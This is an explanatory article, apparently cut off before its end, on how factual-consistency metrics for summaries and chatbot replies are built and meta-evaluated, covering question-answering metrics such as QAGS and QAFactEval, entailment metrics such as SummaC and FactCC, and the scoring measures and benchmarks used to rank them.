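# Why factual-consistency metrics disagree across summarisation and dialogue, and how label errors change their rankings

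## What factual-consistency metrics measure and how they are tested

A factual-consistency metric is a program that estimates whether a source text supports every factual claim in another text, usually one that a language model wrote from that source. The text being checked may be a summary of a news article, a chatbot's reply based on an encyclopedia passage, or one sentence of a search assistant's answer drawn from web pages. Language models often add or distort facts in such texts, which researchers call hallucination. Human checking is slow and expensive, so developers use metrics to compare systems, block faulty outputs and clean training data.

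Some factual-consistency metrics generate questions from the text being checked and look for the answers in the source. Others use models that predict whether one text implies another, and the newest use a large language model to judge whether the source supports the claim. Researchers rank metrics by how well their results match human labels, and the ranking changes with the dataset. In *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022), one metric ranked first of nine on a set of chatbot replies and last on a set of news summaries.

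### Consistency and truth

Honovich and colleagues call a text factually consistent if all its factual information agrees with its grounding text, the source it is checked against. The definition doesn't cover opinions or small talk. In one of their examples of inconsistency, a summary gave Phyllis Schlafly's age at death as 87, but the news article said she was 92. In another, a chatbot discussing skateboarding repeated the kickflip's original name, "magic flip", from the grounding text, but added that the trick "was invented in the 60's", although the grounding text gave no date.

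The summary contradicts its source, and the reply adds a claim that its source doesn't contain. Both count as inconsistent, because consistency is judged only against the source. The reply would be inconsistent even if it gave the right decade for the kickflip's appearance, and a summary that accurately repeats an article's mistake is consistent.

Not everyone counts a true addition to a summary as an error. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. Either kind can be true. One article they examined covered the selection of a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. The journalist's summary and a model's summary both correctly gave the year as 2016. Maynez and colleagues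 argued that such additions are acceptable when they improve a summary and fit the background facts, but noted that the field had no consensus on the point. They also found that more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, so few would be acceptable under this rule.

Under the strict rule in *TRUE*, "2016" makes the summary inconsistent. This strictness is practical because readers differ in what they know and believe about the world, but they can all check the same passage. However, the rule penalises some correct and useful detail. Papers also use "faithful", "grounded", "supported" and "attributable" for roughly the same property.

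### The tasks and their source texts

News summarisation supplied most of the early test material, mainly from two collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with summaries of three or four sentences. XSum pairs BBC articles with a single sentence, the professionally written introduction from the top of each article. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum because existing collections rewarded copying. To test this, they used each article's opening as its summary and measured its overlap in two-word sequences with the human summary (ROUGE-2). The opening scored 18.4 on DailyMail and 11.1 on CNN, but only 1.6 on XSum. About 54% of the two-word sequences in CNN and DailyMail summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 83% in XSum.

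Systems trained on CNN/DailyMail therefore tend to copy heavily, while those trained on XSum have to rephrase. Each XSum summary is the article's introduction, which is removed from the article itself. Maynez and colleagues point out that this introduction often contains true information that the remaining text lacks, so even the human summaries in XSum can fail the strict definition.

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a chatbot's reply should be based on a given passage. The main dataset is *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), a collection of human conversations that draw on Wikipedia. For each informed reply, a crowdworker chose a sentence to base it on from those offered by a retrieval system. In an example from *Augmenting Transformers with KNN-Based Composite Memory for Dialogue* (2020), the remark that a film came out in 1995 is based on the first sentence of the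 article on *Toy Story*. Grounding texts are much shorter in dialogue than in summarisation, with a median length of 21 to 23 words in the three dialogue datasets of *TRUE* and 287 to 550 in its five summarisation datasets.

Summaries of conversations are also labelled "dialogue", which can mislead, because here the conversation is the grounding text and the summary is the text under test. Speakers refer back to each other and qualify what they said, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes these links as more complicated than those in news articles. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example from an interview about airlines. The summary says that some airlines blame weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the transcript, the expert disagrees only about labour. On weather he says, "Weather, I understand."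 A reader has to combine several turns to see that the disagreement about weather is invented.

### Testing a metric against human labels

Meta-evaluation tests the metric itself. Researchers collect many pairs of texts, each with a grounding text and a text that a system wrote from it. People label whether the system's text is consistent with the grounding text, and the metric scores the same pairs without using those labels. Researchers then compare the scores with the labels.

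Researchers can compare a metric with human labels at two levels. At the system level, they average the metric's scores over each summariser's or chatbot's outputs, rank the systems by that average, and check whether human labels give the same order. This is the relevant test for someone choosing between two summarisers. But a metric can rank systems correctly while flagging the wrong summaries. Suppose system A writes 10 inconsistent summaries in 100 and system B writes 20. A metric that flags 10 of A's summaries and 20 of B's gets both the order and the error rates right, even if every summary it flagged was consistent.

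*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) uses Kendall's τ to measure how well a metric ranks systems. τ is the number of pairs of systems the metric puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six systems make 15 pairs, so reversing one pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.87. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4-turbo ranked six systems perfectly (τ = 1.00), even though it accepted 35% of the unsupported sentences in that set as supported. Godbole and Jia add that six systems are too few for a reliable correlation; comparable studies in machine translation have 10 to 16.

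Earlier work on factual consistency mostly reported system-level correlations. Honovich and colleagues evaluated metrics on individual texts instead, because a correlation gives little idea of how well a metric will accept or reject a particular text. Filtering a chatbot's replies before a user sees them and removing bad examples from training data both require that decision.

They also wanted to compare metrics across tasks, since developers had usually tested summary metrics only on summaries and dialogue metrics only on dialogue. So they collected 11 existing datasets with human labels and converted every labelling scheme to a yes or no for the whole text, where a single unsupported statement makes the text inconsistent.

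| Dataset | Task | Texts | Share labelled consistent |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FRANK | Summarisation (CNN/DailyMail and XSum) | 671 | 33.2% |
| SummEval | Summarisation (CNN/DailyMail) | 1,600 | 81.6% |
| MNBM | Summarisation (XSum) | 2,500 | 10.2% |
| QAGS-CNNDM | Summarisation (CNN/DailyMail) | 235 | 48.1% |
| QAGS-XSum | Summarisation (XSum) | 239 | 48.5% |
| BEGIN | Knowledge-grounded dialogue | 836 | 33.7% |
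| Q² | Knowledge-grounded dialogue | 1,088 | 57.7% |
| DialFact | Knowledge-grounded dialogue | 8,689 | 38.5% |
| FEVER | Fact verification | 18,209 | 35.1% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 63,054 | 49.9% |
| PAWS | Paraphrasing | 8,000 | 44.2% |

MNBM, the dataset by Maynez and three colleagues, is named after their initials and contains 500 XSum articles with five summaries each, one of them written by the journalist. BEGIN and Q² contain replies from models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. Q² is also the name of a question-answering metric from the same paper. FEVER and VitaminC consist mostly of short claims that people wrote to be checked against Wikipedia. PAWS contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, which people originally labelled as paraphrases or not. Being a paraphrase is slightly different from being consistent, because a sentence that leaves out half of its source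 can be fully consistent with it without being a paraphrase.

The datasets vary widely in size. Summaries make up 5% of the roughly 105,000 texts and VitaminC alone makes up 60%, so Honovich and colleagues score each metric on each dataset separately and average the results.

### The scores

Every score in this literature comes from the same kind of count. For example, in an invented dataset of 100 summaries, human readers labelled 60 consistent and 40 inconsistent. A metric gives each summary a number between 0 and 1, and any summary above a threshold, here 0.5, counts as "consistent".

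| | Metric: consistent | Metric: inconsistent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human label: consistent | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Human label: inconsistent | 16 | 24 | 40 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that match the human label: (54 + 24)/100, or 78%.

*Recall on consistent texts* is the share of consistent texts that the metric accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. *Recall on inconsistent texts* is the share of inconsistent texts that it rejects, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Many papers call one of these the "true positive rate", but they differ on which. Godbole and Jia count a supported claim as the positive case, whereas *TRUE* treats detecting inconsistent texts as the task.

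*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two recalls, which here is (90% + 60%)/2 = 75%. Each class counts for half of the result, however many texts it has.

*F1* combines recall with precision, the share of a given verdict that is correct. The metric rejected 30 summaries and was right about 24, so its precision on inconsistent texts is 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × (0.80 × 0.60)/(0.80 + 0.60) = 0.69

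The same calculation for consistent texts gives 0.83. The average of the two classes' scores is called *macro F1*, and here it is 0.76. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses macro F1 to score language-model verifiers.

*ROC AUC* uses the metric's scores before any threshold is applied, so it cannot be calculated from the table. It is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, with a tie counting as half. If three consistent texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two inconsistent texts score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs to compare. The consistent text scores higher in five of them and lower in one (0.4 against 0.6), so ROC AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the recall on one class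 against the error rate on the other as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability defined above.

For a metric that outputs only yes or no, ROC AUC equals balanced accuracy. In the table above, the consistent text scores higher in 54% of all pairs and ties in another 42%, which again gives 75% when each tie counts as half. *TRUE* reports ROC AUC multiplied by 100 as its main score.

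### LLM-AggreFact

The texts in TRUE came from older and weaker models than those now in use. The language-model verifiers that followed are usually tested on LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues assembled from ten datasets in 2024. Each item has a grounding text, a claim and a label that marks the claim as supported or unsupported. Most claims are single model-written sentences. LLM-AggreFact excludes datasets with deliberately planted errors, since these may not resemble the errors that models make on their own. The table gives the test portion of each dataset.

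| Dataset | Claims under test | Claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries, judged whole | 558 | 90% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 51% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Sentences from summaries of interviews | 726 | 76% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Sentences from summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 81% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia claims, against the pages they cite | 358 | 31% |
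| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning towards an answer | 1,710 | 23% |
| ClaimVerify | Sentences from AI search engines | 1,088 | 73% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from chatbot answers | 1,566 | 24% |
| ExpertQA | Sentences from answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 80% |
| LFQA | Sentences from long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 59% |

An eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, was added later, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. It contains news summaries, answers based on retrieved passages, and texts that models wrote from Yelp data. The whole collection now has about 59,700 rows, according to lytang's *MiniCheck & LLM-AggreFact* page on Hugging Face.

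Tang and colleagues count any middle category in the original annotations, such as "partially supported", as unsupported. Their main score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets, with the threshold fixed at the midpoint of each metric's range. Later studies have adapted the collection. Seo and colleagues, for example, sampled from all 11 datasets and added three more to cover scientific claims and questions that need several steps of reasoning.

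The conversations in LLM-AggreFact are interviews and meetings that a model summarised. It has no dataset of chat replies based on a Wikipedia passage, like those in BEGIN and Q². A verifier's rank on its leaderboard is therefore only indirect evidence of how well the verifier would check a chatbot's replies.

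## How question-answering metrics compute a score

Question-answering metrics are based on the assumption that a question about a consistent summary should get the same answer from the summary and its article. A different answer, or no answer in the article, suggests an error. The main metrics of this type are QAGS, FEQA, QuestEval, Q² and QAFactEval, which appeared between 2020 and 2022.

### The steps

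These metrics share a procedure, which Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, set out roughly as follows:

1. A language parser picks out *answer spans* in the generated text, usually names and noun phrases.
2. A question-generation model writes a question for each span, to which the span is the answer.
3. A question-answering model tries each question on the generated text itself. If it doesn't return the original span, the metric drops the question as faulty.
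4. The question-answering model answers the remaining questions from the grounding text.
5. The metric compares each of these answers with the original span and averages the results.

As a formula:

score(S) = (1/n) × Σ sim(A(qᵢ, D), aᵢ)

S is the generated text and D is the grounding text. Each of the n answer spans, aᵢ, has a question, qᵢ. A(qᵢ, D) is the answer the model finds in D, and sim is the similarity between that answer and aᵢ, here from 0 to 1.

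The summary that gives the wrong age for Phyllis Schlafly calls her a "US conservative activist", while the article calls her "a leading figure in the US conservative movement". Three invented questions illustrate how a question-answering metric would score this summary.

| Question | Span in the summary | Answer from the article | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Who has died? | Phyllis Schlafly | Phyllis Schlafly | 1.00 |
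| What was Phyllis Schlafly? | US conservative activist | leading figure in the US conservative movement | 0.40 |
| How old was Phyllis Schlafly? | 87 | 92 | 0.00 |

Similarity is measured by *word-overlap F1*, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. In the second row, the answers share two words and contain ten in total, so the F1 is 4/10. The sentence's score is the average of the three rows, (1 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.47. With the correct age, it would score 0.80, falling 0.20 short of a perfect score only because the summary and the article describe Schlafly in different words.

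### Comparing answers by word overlap

QAGS and FEQA both score answers this way. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, define the ideal version of QAGS as an average over every question one could ask about a summary. With the letters used above, their formula is:

QAGS(S) = E over q ~ p(q | S) of sim(p(a | q, D), p(a | q, S))

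Here p(q | S) is the probability of a question given the summary, and p(a | q, D) and p(a | q, S) are the probabilities of each answer given the article and the summary. E is the average over questions, weighted by their probability. No program can go through every possible question, so QAGS generates up to 100 candidates from ten answer spans, filters them and keeps the 20 most probable. For each question, it then takes the best answer from each text and computes the F1 between the two. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, the correlation with human judgements rose from 0.42 with five questions to 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50.

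*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) masks each name or noun phrase in a summary sentence and trains a model to turn the rest into a question. Given "Sally was born in 1958", with the year marked as the answer, the model should produce "When was Sally born?" Durmus et al. expected this to work on many kinds of text because it is close to mechanical rewriting. A sentence's FEQA score is the average F1 over its questions.

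In both metrics, the question-answering model should be able to return "no answer". If a summary invents a fact, the article may not mention it, and a model that always picks some phrase could match the summary's answer by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their model on SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes unanswerable ones. Durmus and colleagues tried versions with and without such questions.

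### Questions from the source: QuestEval

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, wanted a single score for summaries that would also reflect whether they contain the important parts of the article. QuestEval therefore has two halves. The first, *precision*, is the procedure described so far:

Prec(D, S) = (1/|Q(S)|) × Σ F1(A(D, q), r), summed over the pairs (q, r) in Q(S)

Q(S) is the set of questions q generated from the summary, each with its answer r, and |Q(S)| is their number. The second half, *recall*, reverses the direction, with questions from the article and answers from the summary:

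Rec(D, S) = Σ W(q, D) × (1 − P(no answer | S, q)) / Σ W(q, D), summed over the questions in Q(D)

W(q, D) weights each question by its importance. Scialom and colleagues trained a model to predict this weight, counting a question as important if a human-written summary contained an answer to it. Recall depends only on whether the summary seems to answer the question, even if the answer is wrong. They chose this because F1 gives 0 for "ACL" against "Association for Computational Linguistics". They kept F1 for precision, which needs to penalise wrong answers.

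The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

QuestEval = 2 × Prec × Rec/(Prec + Rec)

Combining precision and recall, as QuestEval does, is sensible for measuring overall summary quality but a problem for a consistency metric. Suppose a short summary is entirely correct and covers a quarter of the important questions. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.25 and its QuestEval score is 0.40. A longer summary with one wrong answer in ten and a recall of 0.8 scores 0.85, despite its inconsistency, because it covers more.

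In Scialom and colleagues' own results, the precision half of the metric measured consistency better than the full metric did. Its correlation with human ratings of consistency was 0.47 on SummEval and 0.33 on QAGS-XSum, against 0.42 and 0.29 for the full metric. The full metric was far better on SummEval for relevance, which is about choosing the important content, at 0.39 against 0.22. Kamoi and colleagues used only the precision questions when they tested how well QuestEval detects factual errors. By then, QuestEval's comparison of answers also included a similarity score from a language model and the estimated chance that the question had an answer.

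### Comparing answers by entailment: Q²

Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, built their metric for chatbot replies and changed the comparison step. They used an entailment model, which takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). If a reply says the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed in "LA" and the source has "Los Angeles", word overlap is zero. Q² attaches the question to both answers, so that the model has some context, and checks whether the source's answer implies the reply's answer. Each question then scores:

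- 1 if the answers are identical or the source's answer implies the reply's;
- 0 if they contradict each other or the source has no answer;
- the word-overlap F1 if the model's verdict is neutral.

A reply's score is the average of its question scores. In the Schlafly example, an entailment model might well predict that being a leading figure in the conservative movement entails being a conservative activist. The second question would then score 1, so the sentence with the wrong age would score 0.67 and the corrected sentence would score 1.

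Q² also drops questions that have "I" or "you" as the subject or contain "my" or "your", since a chatbot's personal remarks are not claims about the source. If the filters remove every question, Q² runs the entailment model on the whole reply and scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. This happened for about 20% of randomly chosen replies, so Q² is an entailment metric for a fair number of texts.

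Honovich and colleagues tested three versions of the metric on 600 labelled replies, half of them consistent, to see what each part contributed. They counted a reply as consistent if it scored above 0.5.

| Version | Accuracy | Recall on consistent texts | Recall on inconsistent texts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q² | 77.3% | 67.9% | 86.7% |
| Q² with word overlap in place of entailment | 73.1% | 55.2% | 91.0% |
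| Entailment model on the whole reply, no questions | 65.3% | 46.8% | 83.7% |

The entailment comparison helped because it made Q² reject fewer correct replies, though Q² also accepted a few more inconsistent ones. The threshold was chosen arbitrarily, and a different one would change this balance. The 12-point lead over plain entailment is over one particular entailment model, trained on pairs of short sentences, so it doesn't show that question-answering metrics outperform entailment in general.

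Results reported for "Q²" don't always come from this program. *TRUE* rebuilt it using a much larger language model, T5-11B, to generate the questions, answer them and compare the answers. It also relaxed the filter, so that a question could be kept if the answer from the reply partly matched the original span.

### Which components matter: QAFactEval

Several question-answering metrics existed by 2021, but they differed in every component at once, so it was unclear which differences mattered. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested the components separately in *QAFactEval*, using SummaC, a benchmark of six labelled collections of news summaries. They named the best combination QAFactEval, then replaced one part of it at a time. The full metric had a balanced accuracy of 77.5 on held-out validation data.

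| Component | Choice in QAFactEval | Replacement | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Answer spans | Noun phrases | Names only | 66.4 |
| | | Longest possible noun phrases | 75.7 |
| Question generator | BART-large, trained to rewrite statements | BART-large, trained on SQuAD | 74.3 |
| | | T5-base, trained on SQuAD | 67.0 |
| Question-answering model | ELECTRA-large | UnifiedQA-base, the weakest tried | 75.7 |
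| Comparison of answers | LERC, a learned score | Exact match | 68.4 |
| | | Word-overlap F1 | 71.7 |
| | | Only whether the source has an answer | 73.3 |
| Checks on questions | Filter and zero for unanswerable questions | No filter | 73.8 |
| | | No zero for unanswerable questions | 72.1 |
| | | Neither | 67.4 |

The choice of spans made the largest difference. A summary in the benchmark contains about three names on average but more than ten noun phrases, so a metric limited to names leaves most of the text unchecked. The choice of question generator made the second-largest difference. The best generator wrote longer questions, about 17 words compared with 10 for the others, and mostly reused the summary's wording. The weakest one rephrased more and sometimes added unsupported details, which produced questions the question-answering model couldn't handle.

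LERC, a model trained on 40,000 human judgements of whether two answers to a question match, beat word overlap (F1) by almost six points. Word overlap scored 71.7, which was lower than the 73.3 scored by a version that didn't compare the answers and gave 1 to every question the source could answer. Both of these versions gave 0 to questions the source couldn't answer. On these summaries, word overlap lost more by penalising paraphrases than it gained by catching wrong answers.

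The choice of question-answering model made little difference, with less than two points between the best and the worst. However, every version used ELECTRA-large to determine whether a question had an answer, and the other models supplied only the wording of the answers. Because the answerability check contributed so much to performance, a weaker model in that role might have lowered the results considerably more.

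All six collections contain summaries of CNN/DailyMail or XSum articles, and Fabbri and colleagues chose QAFactEval's components on validation data from the same collections that supplied the final test. The metric is therefore tuned to news summaries, which partly explains its wide lead over QuestEval on that test (77.8 against 68.2). Another reason is that QuestEval also rewards coverage.

### Why averaging hides errors

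The last step of the pipeline, combining the results for each question into one score, is the simplest, but it causes a persistent problem. A summary with a factual error can still score high if most of its other details are correct. In an example from *TRUE*, an article says that French police interviewed the presidential candidate François Fillon and his wife Penelope over claims that she was paid for fake work. The summary says they "have been questioned by police over claims she worked illegally". Being paid for fake work is not the same as working illegally, but nearly everything else in the summary is right. Most of the questions that Q² generated had the same answer in both texts, so the overall score was high.

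If one question out of n fails and the rest match perfectly, the score is 1 − 1/n. That gives 0.67 for three questions, 0.90 for ten and 0.95 for 20, so the same error lowers the score of a long text much less than that of a short one. The human label is "inconsistent" in each case, since one unsupported statement is enough. A ten-question summary with a false claim can score 0.90, while the Schlafly sentence, with every fact correct, scores 0.80 under word overlap, so no threshold can classify both texts correctly.

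*TRUE* suggests taking the lowest score instead of the average, but expects this to cause more false alarms. Wang and colleagues checked 400 QAGS questions by hand, all from XSum summaries, and found that for 8% of them both texts gave correct answers, but in words too different for F1 to match. For example, a question about where some mummified birds were found got "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary, which are both right but share no words. If each of ten questions ran an independent 8% risk of this, a fully consistent summary would have a 57% chance of at least one bad score, which would be enough to reject it under the minimum rule. Averaging reduces the effect of wrong verdicts on single questions, so the minimum only becomes attractive once those verdicts are much more reliable.

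### Bad questions and missing questions

Paraphrases caused few of the problems in that check. Of the 400 questions, 8.75% made no sense. The question-answering model answered 32.5% of the questions wrongly from the article and 1.75% wrongly from the one-sentence summary. Durmus and colleagues did a similar check on 100 questions from FEQA. About 94% of the questions were mostly grammatical and fitted the masked span, and the model behaved correctly on 78%. In 14% it wrongly predicted whether the article contained an answer, and in 16% F1 penalised a correct answer, such as "Donald Trump" compared with "the President of the United States Donald Trump".

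A better question-answering model did not help much, even though a third of the article answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues tried three models, and the one with the best results on SQuAD had the lowest correlation with human judgements on CNN/DailyMail (0.51, against 0.55 for the weakest). Perhaps many of the wrong answers affect consistent and inconsistent summaries alike, which lowers all the scores without changing their order much.

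These metrics miss other errors because no question targets them. Kamoi and colleagues used two collections of news summaries in which people had marked the individual wrong words. Depending on the collection, 24% to 29% of those words were outside names and noun phrases. In the Fillon summary, for example, "worked illegally" is a verb and an adverb, so none of these metrics would choose it as an answer span.

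Such an error can still affect the score if it appears in a question about something else. Kamoi and colleagues call this an inherited error. In their example, a summary correctly says that someone collects matchbox labels but adds "for the past 15 years", which is not in the source. The generated question is "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A good question-answering model should find no answer in the source, so the metric marks the correct phrase "matchbox labels" as wrong. The same could happen with the Schlafly sentence. If the first question were "Who has died at the age of 87?", the article would have no answer, and the score would fall from 0.47 to 0.13.

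The extra zeros happen to help when the metric judges a whole text. Only inconsistent texts contain errors for the questions to inherit, so the zeros lower scores that should be low and offset some of the damage from averaging. This also helps to explain why QAFactEval does better with long questions. On one set of inconsistent XSum summaries, 93% of its questions contained a wrong detail from outside the source, compared with 45% of QuestEval's.

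The individual answers in question-answering metrics are a poor guide to where the error is, although the metrics' developers had presented locating errors as a main advantage. Kamoi and colleagues compared QuestEval and QAFactEval with a crude baseline that marks a word as wrong if it doesn't appear in the article, and the baseline located errors better on all the data they tried. They then had people write 2,186 short, medium and long questions for 150 summaries and fed them to QAFactEval. The human questions located errors no better than the automatic ones. Long questions carry over errors from the summary, short ones are often too vague to have a single answer, and nobody can choose the right length without already knowing where the error is.

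They concluded that developers should prefer entailment metrics to question-answering metrics, arguing that a question containing almost the whole sentence amounts to an entailment check with an extra step that can go wrong. This argument is persuasive for locating errors. Their evidence is weaker for judging whole summaries, since neither question-answering metrics nor the alternatives they tested had a clear advantage across all the data.

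### Question-answering designs in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the older metrics. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarisation system for languages with few resources, uses QAGS and QuestEval for evaluation. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) lists QAGS and QAFactEval among the main approaches, alongside entailment and direct judgement by a language model.

New designs keep the pipeline and give all the steps to a large language model. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, prompt a model to write four to ten questions with answers from a summary, including "why" and "how" questions, and then to answer them from the document. Their consistency score is:

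score = (1/n) × Σ 1(sᵢ > 0.6) × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the similarity of the two answers to question i, and 1(sᵢ > 0.6) is 1 if the similarity is above 0.6 and 0 otherwise. A partial match with a similarity of 0.6 or below therefore counts as 0. With word overlap as the similarity measure, the score for the corrected Schlafly sentence would drop from 0.80 to 0.67, because the 0.40 for "US conservative activist" would become 0. If one answer out of ten were wrong and the other nine matched perfectly, the score would still be 0.90.

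When Nguyen and colleagues used the larger of two language models, their metric's rank correlation with human consistency ratings on SummEval was 0.68, compared with 0.57 for QuestEval. On QAGS-XSum the gain was small, from 0.18 to 0.20. They compared their metric only with three older question-answering metrics, not with QAFactEval, an entailment metric or a language-model verifier.

*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) compares metrics for a related task, detecting information that an answer leaves out. One metric uses question answering, and another uses a language model end to end. The two performed similarly in meta-evaluation, but the same model's answers averaged 0.71 on the first and 0.83 on the second.

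## How entailment metrics and language-model verifiers compute a score

Entailment metrics estimate whether the source implies the generated text, without using questions. Language-model verifiers make the same estimate with a large language model, which either has extra training for the task or follows written instructions. Both check whole statements, so in principle they can catch errors outside names and noun phrases, such as "worked illegally" in the Fillon summary.

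### From entailment to a consistency score

These metrics are based on natural language inference (NLI), which Q² also uses to compare answers. A model reads two texts, a *premise* followed by a *hypothesis*, and labels the pair *entailment*, *contradiction* or *neutral*.

A consistency metric uses the grounding text as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. The wrong age for Phyllis Schlafly is a contradiction, and the added date for the kickflip is neutral. Both texts are inconsistent, so most metrics use only the probability of entailment as the score. If a model gives 0.05 to entailment, 0.15 to neutral and 0.80 to contradiction, the score is 0.05. One of the entailment metrics in *TRUE* works this way. Like the rebuilt Q², it uses T5-11B, further trained on an NLI collection called ANLI.

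### Why the first attempts did poorly

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) tested five NLI models on summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. A summariser generated several summaries of each article, and the one with the highest entailment score replaced the summariser's top-ranked summary. The first test used 107 articles that each had both correct and incorrect summaries among five alternatives. The summariser's top-ranked summary was incorrect for 42.1% of these articles. Re-ranking with BERT, the best NLI model, reduced this to 28.0%, but re-ranking with two of the other models increased it to 45.8% and 51.4%. In a second test on 100 new articles, without BERT, re-ranking raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%.

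Falke and colleagues compared each summary sentence with each article sentence separately, and the models made mistakes even on single pairs, so the length of the articles can't fully explain these results. One article sentence reported that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. An incorrect summary said that the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave this at least a 96% probability of entailment. Falke and colleagues suggested that NLI models make such mistakes because they rely too much on shared words and because their training texts differ from news.

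Using whole articles as input worked even less well. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, McCann and colleagues gave BERT the full article and one summary sentence at a time. When trained on MNLI, a standard NLI collection of sentence pairs, BERT had a balanced accuracy of 51.5%, barely above chance. They still preferred whole articles in principle, because a summary sentence can draw on several parts of an article and a pronoun may refer to something much earlier.

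### SummaC: sentence pairs with better models

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, went back to sentence pairs with newer NLI models. Their simpler metric, SummaC-ZS, uses the same rule as Falke and colleagues:

SummaC-ZS(D, S) = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(Dᵢ, Sⱼ)

Dᵢ is a sentence of the source, Sⱼ is one of the N sentences of the summary, and E is the probability that Dᵢ entails Sⱼ. The metric takes the highest probability for each summary sentence, since one supporting source sentence is enough, and then averages these values over the summary. "ZS" stands for zero-shot, because the method needs no training beyond that of the NLI model.

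In this invented example, a three-sentence article has a two-sentence summary, which gives the wrong month.

| Article sentence | "The council has approved a new bridge." | "Work starts in May." |
|---|---:|---:|
| The council approved a new bridge on Monday. | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| It will cost £4 million. | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Construction begins in March. | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Highest in the column** | **0.97** | **0.04** |

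The score is (0.97 + 0.04)/2 = 0.505. With a threshold of 0.5, this summary would pass, although half of it is wrong. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset using validation data.

Taking the highest value can also produce false matches, because NLI models sometimes give a high entailment probability to an unrelated pair. The articles in one of their datasets average 33 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1% chance of a false match, an unsupported summary sentence would have a 28% chance of at least one.

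The second version, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column instead of its highest value. It counts how many of the probabilities fall into each of 50 equal ranges. With only five ranges, the first column above would become [2, 0, 0, 0, 1], because two values are below 0.2 and one is above 0.8. A small trained layer turns these counts into a score for the summary sentence, and the metric averages the sentence scores as before. The layer has so few weights that 10,000 artificial examples were enough to train it.

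On the SummaC benchmark, average balanced accuracy was 74.4% for SummaC-Conv, 72.1% for SummaC-ZS and 69.4% for QuestEval. Both SummaC versions processed more than 430 articles a minute, compared with 23 for QuestEval. However, a low SummaC-Conv score is harder to trace to a particular source sentence.

Laban and colleagues attributed the earlier failures mainly to giving NLI models too much text at once. Their own comparison of SummaC-ZS with different units of text supports this for only one of two models:

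| Premise | Hypothesis | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Whole article | Whole summary | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole article | One sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Two sentences | One sentence | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting the texts raised the first model's balanced accuracy by 14 points and left the second model's unchanged. The second model did best with the whole article. The two models have different architectures, so the extra training data may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, long input isn't a problem for every NLI model.

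### What the training examples teach

MNLI's premises average only 22 words, and people wrote its hypotheses for the dataset, so its examples don't resemble an article paired with a machine-written summary. Researchers have tried several ways of making more suitable examples.

For FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues made inconsistent examples by applying rules to sentences from news articles. The rules swap a name, number or pronoun for another, or add or remove a "not". In one example, a lien of "$12.6million" becomes "$3.45million". The consistent examples are the original sentences and paraphrases made by translating them into another language and back. BERT trained on these examples had a balanced accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 51.5% on the same test when trained on MNLI. The FactCC model learned to detect the kinds of error the rules produce, in sentences otherwise close to the article's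 wording.

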